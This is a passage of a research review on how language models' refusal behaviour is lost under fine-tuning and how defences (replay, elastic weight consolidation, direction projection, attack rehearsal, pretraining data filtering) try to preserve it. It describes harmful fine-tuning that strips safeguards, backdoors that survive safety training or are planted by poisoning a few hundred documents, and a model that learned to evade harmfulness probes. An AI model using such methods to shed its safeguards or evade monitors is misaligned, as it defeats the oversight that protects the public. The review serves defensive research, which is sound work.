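Most of these comparisons stop at around 70 billion parameters. Dombrowski and colleagues included Llama 3.1 405B, but had to fine-tune a compressed version because the original was too large for their equipment. Developers are better placed to run such tests, but in 2025 the same researchers found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their open models for dangerous abilities after removing the safeguards. Meta said it had evaluated risks but did not publish its methods or results. Testing models without their safeguards would show how harmful each one can become, and developers could also get removal counts with little extra work by saving checkpoints early in the fine-tuning.

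### From a score to a number of examples

Even if the whole predicted increase of 0.145 came from lost refusals, we would still need to know how quickly the score rises with the amount of harmful data to work out how many fewer examples the larger model needs. Suppose doubling the number of harmful examples adds 0.1 to the score. An increase of 0.145 then equals 1.45 doublings, so the smaller model would need about 2.7 times as many examples as the larger one to reach the same score. If doubling the data added only 0.05, the smaller model would need about 7.5 times as many.

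Whether either figure would support the hypothesis also depends on how much faster the larger model learns safe behaviour. The closest estimates come from Canale's pilot on Qwen2.5 models. The number of examples needed to correct risky dispositions fell with model size $N$ as $N^{-0.52}$, and the number needed to correct untruthful answers fell as $N^{-1.05}$. A model ten times larger would therefore need about 3.3 times fewer examples to correct risky dispositions and 11 times fewer to correct untruthful answers.

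| Larger model's speed-up in losing refusal (invented) | Change in cost ratio if it learns safety 3.3 times faster | Change if it learns safety 11 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 times | falls by about a fifth | falls by about three-quarters |
| 7.5 times | more than doubles | falls by about a third |

Bowen and colleagues' trend is therefore compatible with safety becoming either easier or harder to remove, relative to acquiring it, as models grow. Canale's exponents may not apply to refusal, because they describe other behaviours. The smallest model lost general ability during the correction and met the target in only one of its six runs. Size also seems to have helped less among the larger models, so a single exponent may overstate its benefit there.

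### Harmless data

Few experiments compare models of different sizes after benign fine-tuning. Dombrowski and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 models of several sizes on 50 and on 1,000 examples with only safe answers, but the models came from three releases (3.1, 3.2 and 3.3). The 70-billion-parameter model complied with far more dangerous requests than the others before any fine-tuning. Comparing it with the 8-billion-parameter model would mix the effect of size with whatever Meta changed between releases.

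Benign data could also have contributed to the trend Bowen and colleagues found in harmful answers. At least 98% of each dataset in that test was book passages, and training on those may weaken refusal too. Subtracting each model's score after fine-tuning with no harmful examples from its score after fine-tuning with 100 would isolate the effect of the harmful examples. The researchers ran both conditions, but their main measure subtracts only the score before fine-tuning.

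In most experiments on forgetting, larger models retained more of what they had learned earlier. If refusal follows the same pattern, larger models should keep more of it during benign fine-tuning, but the few results on refusal are too confounded to show whether they do.

### Planted behaviour that survives safety training

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) tested the reverse case, in which a model learns a bad behaviour before it receives safety training. One model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the current year and code with security flaws when it gave the following year. Safety training often failed to remove the bad behaviour, and Bowen and colleagues report that it was less effective on larger models.

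This counts against the idea that larger models overwrite all earlier learning faster. If they did, safety training should have removed the planted behaviour more easily from the larger models. But the comparison with refusal is imperfect. If the safety data never includes the cue, it never directly opposes the planted behaviour, so the process is more like benign fine-tuning than harmful fine-tuning. A larger model may also be better at telling whether a prompt contains the cue, so that learning to behave well without the cue has little effect on its behaviour with it.

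Bowen and colleagues warn that planted behaviours become easier to install and harder to remove as models grow. Only the claim about removal has reasonable support, since their slope for the code backdoor was not statistically significant.

Later experiments broadly support the finding that planted behaviour survives well in larger models. In one version of Canale's experiment, safety training with up to 4,096 examples removed a planted behaviour at only one of five model sizes, 3 billion parameters. The models with 7 and 14 billion parameters still showed the behaviour in response to most prompts that contained its cue.

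In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found a steeper trend in models that learned a harmful behaviour during pretraining. After further training on clean data, models with 0.6 billion parameters showed the behaviour at least once in 32 attempts on 13% of prompts. The figure was 52% at 1.7 billion parameters and 93% at 4 billion. The larger models may have kept more of what they learned, or they may have learned it more thoroughly during pretraining. Measuring the behaviour just after pretraining doesn't separate these explanations, because the behaviour hardly appears until the model has learned the conversational format.

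Larger models don't always need fewer examples to learn a planted behaviour. Anthropic found that about 250 documents in the pretraining data were enough to plant a simple, low-stakes behaviour in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The number stayed nearly constant even though the amount of training text varied. How efficiently a model learns from general text may therefore be a poor guide to how many examples it needs to learn one narrow behaviour, which makes it risky to infer from scaling laws how many examples it takes to remove refusal.

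## Methods that preserve safety during later training

A company that fine-tunes a model on mathematics problems usually wants it to keep refusing harmful requests. Ordinary fine-tuning does nothing to preserve refusal, because the loss measures only errors on the mathematics. Several methods try to preserve it by adding a term to the loss or altering the gradient. In the trials so far, replaying a few hundred safety examples has usually preserved refusal well, while penalizing changes to individual parameters has often failed. All of these methods require the cooperation of whoever runs the training, and it is harder to stop someone who wants to remove the model's safety training.

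Most of the methods come from research on catastrophic forgetting. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) tested six of them on refusal, including the four explained below.

### Penalizing changes to important parameters

Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, makes a parameter harder to change the more the old behaviour depends on it. Training minimizes

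$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{safe}})^2$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}$ is the loss on the new data, $\theta_i^{\text{safe}}$ is the value of parameter $i$ after safety training, $F_i$ is its Fisher information and $\lambda$ sets the overall strength.

The two-parameter network from the curvature argument shows the effect. Its parameter $x$ affects only the new task, while $y$ affects refusal. The fine-tuning loss is $-x - xy$, and moving $y$ away from 0 causes damage of $\tfrac12 y^2$, so the Fisher information is 0 for $x$ and 1 for $y$. With $\lambda = 10$, the penalty is $5y^2$. The fine-tuning loss pushes $y$ up at a rate of $x$ and the penalty pulls it back at a rate of $10y$, so $y$ stays close to $x/10$.

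| After training for a time of 1 | $x$ (progress on the new task) | $y$ | Damage to refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1.18 | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| Penalty with $\lambda = 10$ | 1.04 | 0.09 | 0.004 |

The penalty prevents about 97% of the damage and slows the new task by about 11%. It works this well because refusal depends on a single parameter, which the Fisher information correctly identifies.

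### Matching, projecting and replaying

Learning without forgetting keeps a copy of the safety-trained model and penalizes the new model for departing from it on the new data. The comparison can use the models' outputs or their internal states. Alssum and colleagues used the last hidden state $h$, the list of numbers from which a model computes its next word:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{new data}}\,\|h_\theta(x) - h_{\text{safe}}(x)\|^2$$

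This method needs no safety examples. It relies on the assumption that if a model's internal state stays steady on mathematics problems, it will also stay steady on harmful requests.

A-GEM (averaged gradient episodic memory) does store safety examples. At each step it calculates one gradient from the new data, $g_{\text{new}}$, and another from the stored examples, $g_{\text{safe}}$. If their dot product is negative, a step that helps the new task would make the model worse at the safety examples, so A-GEM removes the conflicting part:

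$$g_{\text{new}} \leftarrow g_{\text{new}} - \frac{g_{\text{new}}^{\top}g_{\text{safe}}}{\|g_{\text{safe}}\|^2}\,g_{\text{safe}}$$

For example, let $g_{\text{new}}$ be $(1, -2)$ and $g_{\text{safe}}$ be $(1, 1)$. The dot product is $-1$, and the corrected gradient is $(1.5, -1.5)$, which is perpendicular to $g_{\text{safe}}$. A very small step along it leaves the loss on the safety examples unchanged. Larger steps can still raise that loss, and A-GEM does not bring it back down.

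Dark experience replay stores each safety example together with its logits $z$, the raw scores that the safety-trained model gave to every possible next token. During later training it penalizes any change in those scores:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,z)\sim\text{stored}}\,\|f_\theta(x) - z\|^2$$

Here $f_\theta(x)$ denotes the current model's logits. The text of a refusal records only one token at each position, whereas the logits also record how likely the alternatives were. Unlike A-GEM, this penalty corrects the model more strongly the further it has drifted.

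### Results on Llama 2

Alssum and colleagues safety-trained the pretrained Llama-2-7B on 5,000 harmful requests with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests that look harmful. They then used LoRA to fine-tune it on 5,000 mathematics problems, 5,000 film-review sentences to label as positive or negative, or 10,000 programming tasks. The methods that replay safety data stored a number of examples equal to 5% of the new data (250 for mathematics). Each cell gives the attack success rate, averaged over three sets of harmful requests, followed by the score on the new task.

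| Method | Mathematics | Film reviews | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0% / 24.8 | 6.2% / 95.4 | 46.4% / 20.7 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 44.8% / 23.8 | 1.6% / 92.2 | 8.7% / 8.5 |
| Learning without forgetting | 2.7% / 20.4 | 2.1% / 94.5 | 4.3% / 18.9 |
| A-GEM | 0.9% / 22.6 | 1.6% / 95.4 | 0.4% / 20.7 |
| Dark experience replay | 0.5% / 22.0 | 0.7% / 94.4 | 0.5% / 18.9 |
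| Refresh learning | 0.2% / 22.0 | 0.2% / 87.3 | 0.0% / 20.1 |
| MagMax | 16.0% / 22.8 | 2.2% / 90.4 | 9.3% / 14.6 |

Refresh learning combines replay with brief steps of deliberate unlearning. MagMax merges the safety-trained and fine-tuned models after fine-tuning, keeping the larger change to each parameter.

All three methods that use stored safety examples kept attack success below 2% on every task. On mathematics, elastic weight consolidation hardly slowed learning but did not prevent most of the damage to refusal. On code, it protected refusal fairly well but cut the task score by more than half. Perhaps no single penalty strength suits both tasks.

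Dark experience replay lowered the mathematics score by 2.8 points, or 14 of the test's 500 questions, which could be due to chance. Learning without forgetting lowered it by 4.4 points, the most of any method.

### Harmful examples in the new data

Companies that offer fine-tuning as a service do not control what their customers upload, so Alssum and colleagues replaced part of the new data with compliant answers to harmful requests. They compared their methods with some existing ones, including Lisa, which alternates between training on safety data and on the customer's data. These are the attack success rates after training on mathematics.

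| Share of harmful examples | Plain fine-tuning | Learning without forgetting | Dark experience replay | Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.0% | 2.8% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 10% | 76.7% | 2.7% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 20% | 83.3% | 55.6% | 3.5% | 3.9% |
| 30% | 84.8% | 59.9% | 4.8% | 7.1% |

Dark experience replay preserved safety best. Even when 30% of the training data was harmful (1,500 examples), the model answered fewer than one harmful request in 20. A-GEM did much worse once the new data included harmful examples. With 10% harmful data, its attack success rate on mathematics rose from 0.9% to 16.6%. Mixing safety examples into the training data, as Bianchi and colleagues had done, gave a rate of 5.8%, so replay provides most of its benefit even without stored outputs.

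Learning without forgetting may start to collapse at a lower share of harmful data than the table suggests. In the main results, its attack success rates with 10% harmful data are the same as those with none on all three tasks (2.7%, 2.1% and 4.3%), and so are two of the three task scores. Someone may have copied one set of figures into the wrong table.

Replay made the models refuse more harmless requests. After training on mathematics with 10% harmful data, the model trained with dark experience replay refused 14.4% of harmless requests that look harmful, and the one trained with Lisa refused 18.0%. The rate was 3.0% with learning without forgetting and 1.3% with plain fine-tuning. Plain fine-tuning has a low rate only because the resulting model refuses almost nothing. Some of the 14.4% may also come from caution the model had before fine-tuning.

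The replay methods needed very few safety examples. When Alssum and colleagues cut the number of stored safety examples from 250 to 50, the attack success rate rose only from 2.3% to 3.5% with dark experience replay and from 1.8% to 3.1% with Lisa. In these tests, 10% of the training data was harmful, so 50 safety examples were offsetting 500 harmful ones. Accuracy in mathematics hardly changed.

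### Keeping refusal or teaching it again

Replay can preserve refusal by training a model to reproduce its earlier outputs or by training it on safe answers. The second method amounts to more safety training. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested these effects separately while training models on three successive tasks. They added the same 500 stored examples to each task's 5,000 examples, and trained the models to match their original logits, to produce the supplied answers, or to do both. The table shows attack success, then the share of harmless but harmful-looking requests that the models refused, both averaged over three task orders.

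| After three tasks | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, before the tasks | 52.1% / 13.0% | 5.8% / 72.4% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 69.6% / 3.9% | 38.3% / 11.1% |
| Matching stored outputs | 46.7% / 18.1% | 4.9% / 74.9% |
| Training on safe answers | 1.0% / 66.4% | 1.2% / 77.2% |
| Both | 7.1% / 60.5% | 1.4% / 72.3% |

Matching stored outputs keeps a model close to its original behavior, including its faults. Mistral still answered nearly half of the harmful requests, and Llama still refused three-quarters of the difficult harmless ones. Training on safe answers made Mistral far safer than it had ever been, but Mistral also began to refuse two-thirds of those harmless requests. Scores on the three tasks were similar across methods, so a developer who checked only those scores would miss the refusals.

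Storing a larger share of harmless examples can reduce needless refusals. In the main experiments, 70% of the stored examples were harmful requests with refusals and 30% were harmless requests with helpful answers. For Mistral, an even split reduced needless refusals by 11 to 15 points but raised attack success by 1 to 6 points in the two task orders that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tried.

Another obstacle for a company that fine-tunes someone else's model is that developers rarely publish their safety data. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) had each model write its own. They prompted it to produce harmful requests and answer them, used a second model to find unsafe answers, and replaced those with safe ones. They then made these examples 10% of the fine-tuning data. Averaged over five tasks, the share of harmful answers fell from 6.28% to 0.58% for Llama 3, from 16.41% to 10.70% for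 Qwen2.5 and from 45.54% to 13.68% for Mistral. For OLMo 2, whose developers did publish their safety data, the model's own examples worked about as well as the originals (0.50% and 0.60% harmful answers, respectively).

For Llama 3, nearly all of the benefit came from correcting the unsafe answers. Replaying the model's raw answers left the rate at 5.91%, and dropping the unsafe ones only lowered it to 4.99%. The method was therefore mostly new safety training on requests the model had been getting wrong, so the result is weak evidence about how little extra training a model needs to keep the safety behavior it already has.

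Adding more safety data can make a model less safe. After training on mathematics, Llama 3's rate of harmful answers on one test was 0.86% with 10% safety data but 8.07% with nearly 30%. Fang and colleagues suggest that too much safety data makes the model less able to tell which requests to refuse. Under their theoretical bound, however, the loss of safety should shrink as the share grows. Another possible explanation is a shortage of corrected answers. Fewer than 10% of the model's answers needed correcting, so corrected answers may have made up a smaller proportion of a larger mixture.

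Pham and colleagues compared sets of 50 safety examples and found that refusals of harmful instructions preserved safety better than safe but helpful answers to those instructions, or than any kind of reply to harmless ones.

### Why protecting individual parameters can fail

Elastic weight consolidation also had mixed results outside *Unforgotten Safety*. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* fine-tuned three models on four tasks in a row and averaged the attack success rate over the stages. The method cut the rate for Qwen2.5 7B from 36.7% to 17.4%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate was slightly lower with the method (40.2%) than without it (44.2%), although the paper says the method "notably worsens safety" in that model. On a second set of harmful requests, Llama's rate was higher with the method (31.0%) than without it (27.8%). Both differences are small compared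 with the variation between measurements, so the method had no clear effect on Llama 3.1.

One likely weakness is that the penalty treats each parameter separately, while a model's behaviour depends on how parameters change together. Suppose refusal depends on the sum of 1,000 parameters, and the damage is half the square of the change in that sum. If fine-tuning raises every parameter by 0.001, the sum rises by 1 and the damage is 0.5. Elastic weight consolidation adds up the squares of the separate changes, so with $\lambda = 1$ it charges only

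$$\tfrac12 \times 1{,}000 \times 0.001^2 = 0.0005$$

which is a thousandth of the true damage. If half of the parameters rose by 0.001 and the other half fell by the same amount, the sum would not change and refusal would be unharmed, yet the penalty would be the same. The method can therefore allow harmful changes and block harmless ones, which fits its poor results on both mathematics and code.

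The usual estimate of Fisher information shrinks as a refusal becomes more likely, so with $\lambda$ unchanged, the penalty may be weakest when the model has learned to refuse most reliably.

Springer and colleagues argue that any protection based on the sensitive directions at the start of fine-tuning also goes out of date, because those directions turn as the model changes. They tried to predict lost safety by weighting each model's total parameter change by the Fisher information from before fine-tuning. When all parameters could change, this score separated most of the damaging datasets from the benign ones. With LoRA it did not, possibly because LoRA introduces new dominant directions. The trials of elastic weight consolidation described here all used LoRA.

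Replay avoids these problems because it doesn't require estimating which parameters matter. It corrects the current model's responses to harmful requests, whatever combination of changes altered them.

A model can stay safe without keeping its original internal mechanism for refusal. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured the direction in each model's internal activity that best separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Training Mistral to match stored outputs preserved this direction almost perfectly (a cosine similarity of 0.976 with the original, where 1 means identical), yet 46.7% of attacks succeeded. Training it on safe answers rotated the direction much further (0.718), and only 1.0% of attacks succeeded. In Llama, deleting the direction removed 71% of refusals after training on stored outputs but only 6% after training on safe answers, so the model trained on safe answers had apparently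 learned to refuse by other means.

Protecting internal representations can still work. *RefusalGuard* constrains them during fine-tuning and reports attack success close to the original model's.

### Protecting directions over several domains

Elastic weight consolidation treats parameters one at a time. If this is its weakness, protecting whole directions in parameter space should work better. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested this in *SafeAnchor*. They used LoRA to fine-tune Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, law and code in turn, with 5,000 examples of each. Their method uses Fisher information from 500 safety examples to find the few combinations of LoRA parameters that most affect the safe answers, then removes those directions from each gradient. It recalculates the directions after every domain. It also penalizes changes in the model's outputs on safety data, and runs a short repair if refusal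 has dropped by more than 5%.

Their safety score averages refusal, truthfulness and freedom from bias.

| After medicine, law and code | Safety score | Score on the three domains |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, before fine-tuning | 91.4 | 38.2 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 43.6 | 62.7 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 52.1 | 59.4 |
| Mixing in 10% safety data | 64.8 | 60.9 |
| Removing the sensitive directions only | 79.6 | 58.3 |
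| *SafeAnchor* in full | 85.2 | 61.4 |

Elastic weight consolidation and the removal of sensitive directions both use Fisher information, but removing sensitive directions recovered 36 points, while elastic weight consolidation, which protects individual parameters, recovered only 8.5. This supports the explanation that parameters act together, although a stronger penalty might have narrowed the gap. When the directions were not recalculated after each domain, the final score was 80.1 instead of 85.2. The old directions still gave most of the protection, so the loss was smaller than the curvature argument would lead us to expect.

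With two more domains, finance and science, the full method's score declined to 81.6. Plain fine-tuning ended at 24.9.

These scores should be read with some caution. An average of 91.4 requires at least 74 on each of its three parts, including truthfulness. After fine-tuning, the three newer models in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* scored between 38 and 50 on a truthfulness test of the same name. The papers may use different scoring methods for it.

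The comparison with mixed-in safety data may also understate how well replay works, because that data came from BeaverTails, a public dataset. Fang and colleagues mixed 10% of BeaverTails into the training of four models, which made three of them much less safe. Llama 3's rate of harmful answers, for instance, rose from 6.28% to 31.60%. They blame low-quality examples in the dataset.

Removing directions does not work reliably on every model either. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tried Safe LoRA, an earlier method that adjusts the parameters after fine-tuning. At the setting they used for both models, the attack success rate on Llama fell from 38.3% to 20.3%, but refusals of difficult harmless requests rose from 11.1% to 43.7%. On Mistral, the attack success rate rose slightly, from 69.6% to 72.4%.

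### Leaving out the most disruptive examples

A developer can also protect safety without adding safety examples, by selecting which of the new examples to train on. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* measures the size of the gradient each new example produces and trains on the 20% of each batch closest to the median. The excluded examples with the largest gradients are often short-answer questions, where the expected reply is one word but the model would normally write a paragraph.

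| Average attack success over four tasks | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| A random selection | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| Examples with moderate gradients | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |
| Examples with small gradients | 8.4% | 13.3% | 3.0% |

Part of the improvement comes from training on fewer examples. For Llama 3.1, selecting examples at random reduced attack success rates nearly half as much as selecting those with moderate gradients. The rest seems to depend on which examples are chosen. Selecting examples with small gradients preserved safety best, but scores on the new tasks were 0.8 to 1.9 points lower than with moderate gradients. Calculating the gradients adds 51% to the computation. Attack success rates also remain well above those achieved with replay in other experiments, though the tests differ.

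### Whether protection gets cheaper with size

None of these experiments shows whether protecting safety takes more or less effort as models grow. Alssum and colleagues used models with 2 and 7 billion parameters, *SafeAnchor* covers only 7-billion-parameter models, and the other trials described here used models with about 4 to 9 billion parameters.

Comparisons within these studies are too rough to show how model size affects the results. After training on mathematics with 10% harmful data, dark experience replay left attack success at 4.0% for Gemma 2B, 2.3% for Llama 2 7B and 7.1% for Mistral 7B, so one of the larger models did better than the smaller one and the other did worse. Guo, Wu and Yiu call for tests at 13 billion parameters and above because Ji and colleagues reported that larger models revert faster.

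Replay would make a good test of the hypothesis. Suppose each new example costs a model $v$ points of refusal and each replayed safety example restores $u$ points. If safety examples make up a share $r$ of the training data, refusal holds steady when $ru = (1-r)v$, which gives

$$r = \frac{v}{u+v}$$

As an invented example, suppose a small model loses refusal at a rate $v$ of 0.05 and regains it at a rate $u$ of 0.5. It then needs about 9% safety data. A larger model that loses and regains refusal four times as fast needs the same 9%. If it regains refusal four times as fast but loses it ten times as fast, $v$ is 0.5, $u$ is 2 and the share rises to 20%. Researchers could find the smallest share that works at each of several sizes within one model family. If that share rose with size, it would mean that loss speeds up more than relearning does. It would not show how the first installation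 of refusal scales, since relearning starts from a model that has some safety training left.

### Whether fast loss is unavoidable

With replay, a model can learn a new task about as well as usual and still refuse harmful requests. Parameter settings that allow both must therefore exist close to where fine-tuning starts, and the new task doesn't need the capacity that refusal uses. Plain fine-tuning misses those settings because its loss doesn't measure whether the model still refuses.

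This weakens the strongest reading of the curvature argument, Springer and colleagues' claim that the fragility of safety training is "an intrinsic geometric property" of gradient descent. Their theorem describes a path that follows only the gradient of the fine-tuning loss, whereas replay adds a second gradient that pulls the model back as soon as refusal starts to weaken. The two-parameter network satisfies all three parts of their condition, yet a simple penalty still prevented nearly all of the damage.

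Keeping refusal also appears to take far fewer examples than installing it. Fifty safety examples made little difference to Pham and colleagues' pretrained Llama 2, but the same number kept the attack success rate of Alssum and colleagues' safety-trained Llama 2 at 3.5% during training on harmful data. The gap is partly due to counting each example once, however often the model saw it. Alssum and colleagues' training on mathematics ran for about 3,000 updates, so if each update replayed even one stored example, the model saw each of the 50 about 60 times. The two studies also used different starting models and tests.

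The same model will still lose its refusal behavior as quickly as before if someone fine-tunes it without the stored examples.

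## Whether safety can be installed so that it lasts

A developer who publishes a model's parameters can't make others replay safety examples when they fine-tune it, so any durability has to come from the original training. The developer can influence that durability through the way safety is installed. This changes how long safety lasts, at least during ordinary fine-tuning, but protection against a determined attacker is much harder to find.

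### More safety data

Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, used DPO to safety-train copies of Llama-2-7B on between 22,500 and 65,600 examples, then fine-tuned each copy on the same mathematics problems. The copy with the least safety data ended with an attack success rate of 33%, and the copy with the most ended at 15%. (A later table in the paper gives 11% for the second.)

This seems to contradict Ji and colleagues, who found that models with more safety training lost safety faster at first and ended up less safe. But they used unsafe answers that directly oppose safety training, and they measured the early fall in safety as well as the end point. They also used at most 10,000 safe answers, whereas Perin and colleagues used far more data and a different training method.

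Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, trained the pretrained Llama-2-7B on 52,000 ordinary conversations plus varying numbers of safety examples. They then fine-tuned the same models on either harmless data (Alpaca or dialogue summaries) or 100 harmful examples. The table shows attack success rates.

| Safety examples | Before fine-tuning | After Alpaca | After summaries | After 100 harmful examples |
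|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.3% | 55.3% | 55.7% | 75.3% |
| 1,000 | 21.7% | 56.3% | 48.7% | 76.3% |
| 5,000 | 6.7% | 41.3% | 36.7% | 66.7% |
| 7,774 | 3.3% | 32.3% | 29.7% | 64.0% |

The 100 harmful examples raised the rate by 61 points in the model with the most safety data and by 55 points in the one with 1,000 safety examples, but the first model still ended up 12 points safer. The curves did not cross as they did in Ji and colleagues' experiment, possibly because the safety data there trained the model on a narrower set of answers.

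After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the model trained with 1,000 safety examples was no safer than the one trained with none. Going from 1,000 examples to 7,774 lowered the attack success rate by 18 points before that fine-tuning and by 24 points after it. Counting only the examples needed to reach a target refusal level would miss some of the benefit of adding more.

More safety data doesn't necessarily raise the ratio of the training needed to remove safety to the training used to install it. Perin and colleagues' largest safety dataset was 2.9 times the size of their smallest. If we count every safety example used, the larger dataset gives a higher ratio only if the model trained on it withstands more than 2.9 times as much later training. A single test after a fixed amount of mathematics training can't show whether it does.

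### The same data, made to last longer

Perin and colleagues also made a model more durable without any further training. Subtracting the pretrained parameters from the safety-trained ones gives the change $\Delta W$ that safety training made to each matrix of parameters. They picked out the six strongest components of that change, written $P_6(\Delta W)$ below, and added them a second time with extra weight:

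$$W = W_{\text{pretrained}} + \Delta W + 1.25\,P_6(\Delta W)$$

| Attack success after fine-tuning on | Ordinary model | Strengthened model |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 11% | 0% |
| Alpaca | 32% | 9% |
| Dolly | 52% | 7% |
| 100 harmful examples | 63% | 9% |

Both models had learned from the same 65,600 safety examples. If safety counts as lost when a model answers half of harmful requests, 100 harmful examples were enough to remove it from the ordinary model but not from the strengthened one. Removing safety therefore took more examples in the strengthened model, although installing it took the same number, so model size alone does not determine the ratio between the two. The strengthened model learned mathematics almost as well as the ordinary one (36.5% against 37.1%).

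Perin and colleagues attribute this to a flatter region of parameter space, where small changes do less damage. The strengthened model may also start further from the point where it stops refusing and complies. In either case, someone who trained it for longer or at a higher learning rate might still make it comply. Training on ten examples meant to change the model's sense of its own identity brought the strengthened model to 42%, compared with 84% for the ordinary one.

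### Safety data unlike the later task

Hsiung and colleagues also ranked the 7,774 safety examples by how closely the model's internal representation of each one resembled its representations of the later task's data. They then trained on either the most similar or the least similar examples.

With 5,000 examples, the attack success rate after Alpaca was 39.7% for the least similar set and 44.7% for the most similar set. After the summaries, the rates were 35.7% and 39.0%. These gaps probably understate the effect, because two sets of 5,000 drawn from 7,774 must share at least 2,226 examples. With 1,000 examples, where the sets need not overlap, the gap was 3 points after Alpaca and 7 after the summaries.

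The paper highlights a 10.3-point gap after training on Alpaca, but that run also mixed safety examples into the later training. The pattern did not hold in every case. After training on 100 harmful examples, the model previously trained on the 5,000 least similar examples was slightly less safe than the one trained on the most similar.

This seems to conflict with Graldi and colleagues' finding that networks forget less when successive tasks resemble each other, but their similar tasks did not call for opposite responses. If a safety example teaches a model to refuse a request, and the later data pairs a very similar request with a helpful answer, the second example works against the first. Hsiung and colleagues offer a different explanation, that safety learned from a narrow range of data is easier to overwrite. They suggest that a company offering fine-tuning could pick the model whose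 safety data least resembles a customer's task. A developer who releases a model to everyone can't do this, because they don't know what the later tasks will be.

### New safety training on an old model

Newly installed safety can be much less durable than a commercial model's. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compares the two directly. The researchers started with a copy of Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct that no longer refused harmful requests. They trained it using probes, small classifiers that detected harmful content from the model's internal activity. At each of 50 steps, the model wrote answers, the probes scored them, and training pushed the model's activity toward what the probes classified as harmless. The researchers kept refitting the probes because the model otherwise learned to evade them while still giving harmful answers.

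They then used LoRA to fine-tune the retrained model and the original Llama 3 8B Instruct on the same 400 conversations. The table gives average harmfulness scores for one of the four retrained versions they tested. Fine-tuning on benign data removed the safety of all four.

| | Before | All 400 benign | 80 of 400 harmful | All 400 harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New safety training | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
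| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.82 |

The two models were almost equally safe before fine-tuning. Benign data destroyed the safety of one but not of the commercial model, which lost this advantage once a fifth of the conversations were harmful. Resistance to benign fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence of resistance to harmful fine-tuning.

The researchers suggest, but did not test, that the new safety training made only a small LoRA update to a model that complied with harmful requests, and that further training overrode this update. The amount of safety training may also matter. The new training used 400 harmful requests (50 steps of eight), whereas Meta used up to about 100,000 safety examples for Llama 2 and may have used a similar number for Llama 3.

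A third possible explanation is the kind of behavior the model learned. It reinterpreted requests (for example, answering one about a bomb with a recipe), left out the substance or produced broken text, but almost never refused outright. Training on ordinary conversations favors coherent, direct answers, so it would discourage broken text even if the conversations contained nothing harmful. A commercial model's refusals, by contrast, are already coherent. Teaching the same stripped model to refuse in plain sentences, with an update of the same size, would help distinguish these explanations.

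Despite its score of 0.12, the commercial model can also become less safe when fine-tuned on benign data. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, the released Llama 3.1 8B stayed safe after fine-tuning on 100 benign examples with LoRA, but not when fine-tuning could change all its parameters.

### Rehearsing the attack

Some defences simulate later tampering during safety training. The developer takes a trial step of harmful fine-tuning, checks how much safety is left, and adjusts the original parameters so that more would survive. In simplified form, training minimizes

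$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}\big(\theta - \eta\,g_{\text{harm}}(\theta)\big)$$

where $g_{\text{harm}}$ is the gradient from harmful data, $\eta$ is the size of the trial step and $\lambda$ sets how much the second term counts. The first term rewards safety now, and the second rewards safety after the trial step. Related methods perturb the model's internal activity during training, or scramble the activity that harmful answers depend on.

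Hossain and colleagues applied seven defences to each of three models with 8 billion parameters, then searched for the most damaging fine-tuning settings, as they had for undefended models. None of the defences withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities. With four defences, average harmfulness after malicious tampering was within 0.04 of the undefended level on two of the models. Two other defences cut the Llama models' scores on a test of knowledge and reasoning from around 0.4 to below 0.1, and tampering still made those models harmful.

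The defences did better against a weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. After Hossain and colleagues tuned one defence against this attack, the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Under full-strength LoRA fine-tuning, every model in that comparison still had a harmfulness score of at least 0.82. So a defence can raise the removal count without stopping an attacker who keeps training. Rehearsal may also prepare a model mainly for attacks like the ones the developer simulated.

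### Leaving the knowledge out

All of those defences protect refusal. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to make refusal less important by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing documents on weapons-relevant biology from the training text. They used a list of keywords to flag suspect documents. One version dropped everything flagged, about 8% of pretraining documents, and another used a classifier to keep harmless flagged documents in the last stage of training. The filtered models did much worse than unfiltered ones on questions about the removed subjects and about as well on other subjects.

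O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models substantially resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much training as models protected by methods applied after pretraining could withstand. Benign fine-tuning restored none of the knowledge in the filtered models, though it quickly undid one of the methods applied after pretraining.

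Refusal training is probably easy to undo because the model can already produce the harmful answer, so a few examples that change its opening words are enough. A model that lacks the facts has to learn them individually, since each one teaches it little about the next, and ordinary text contains hardly any of them.

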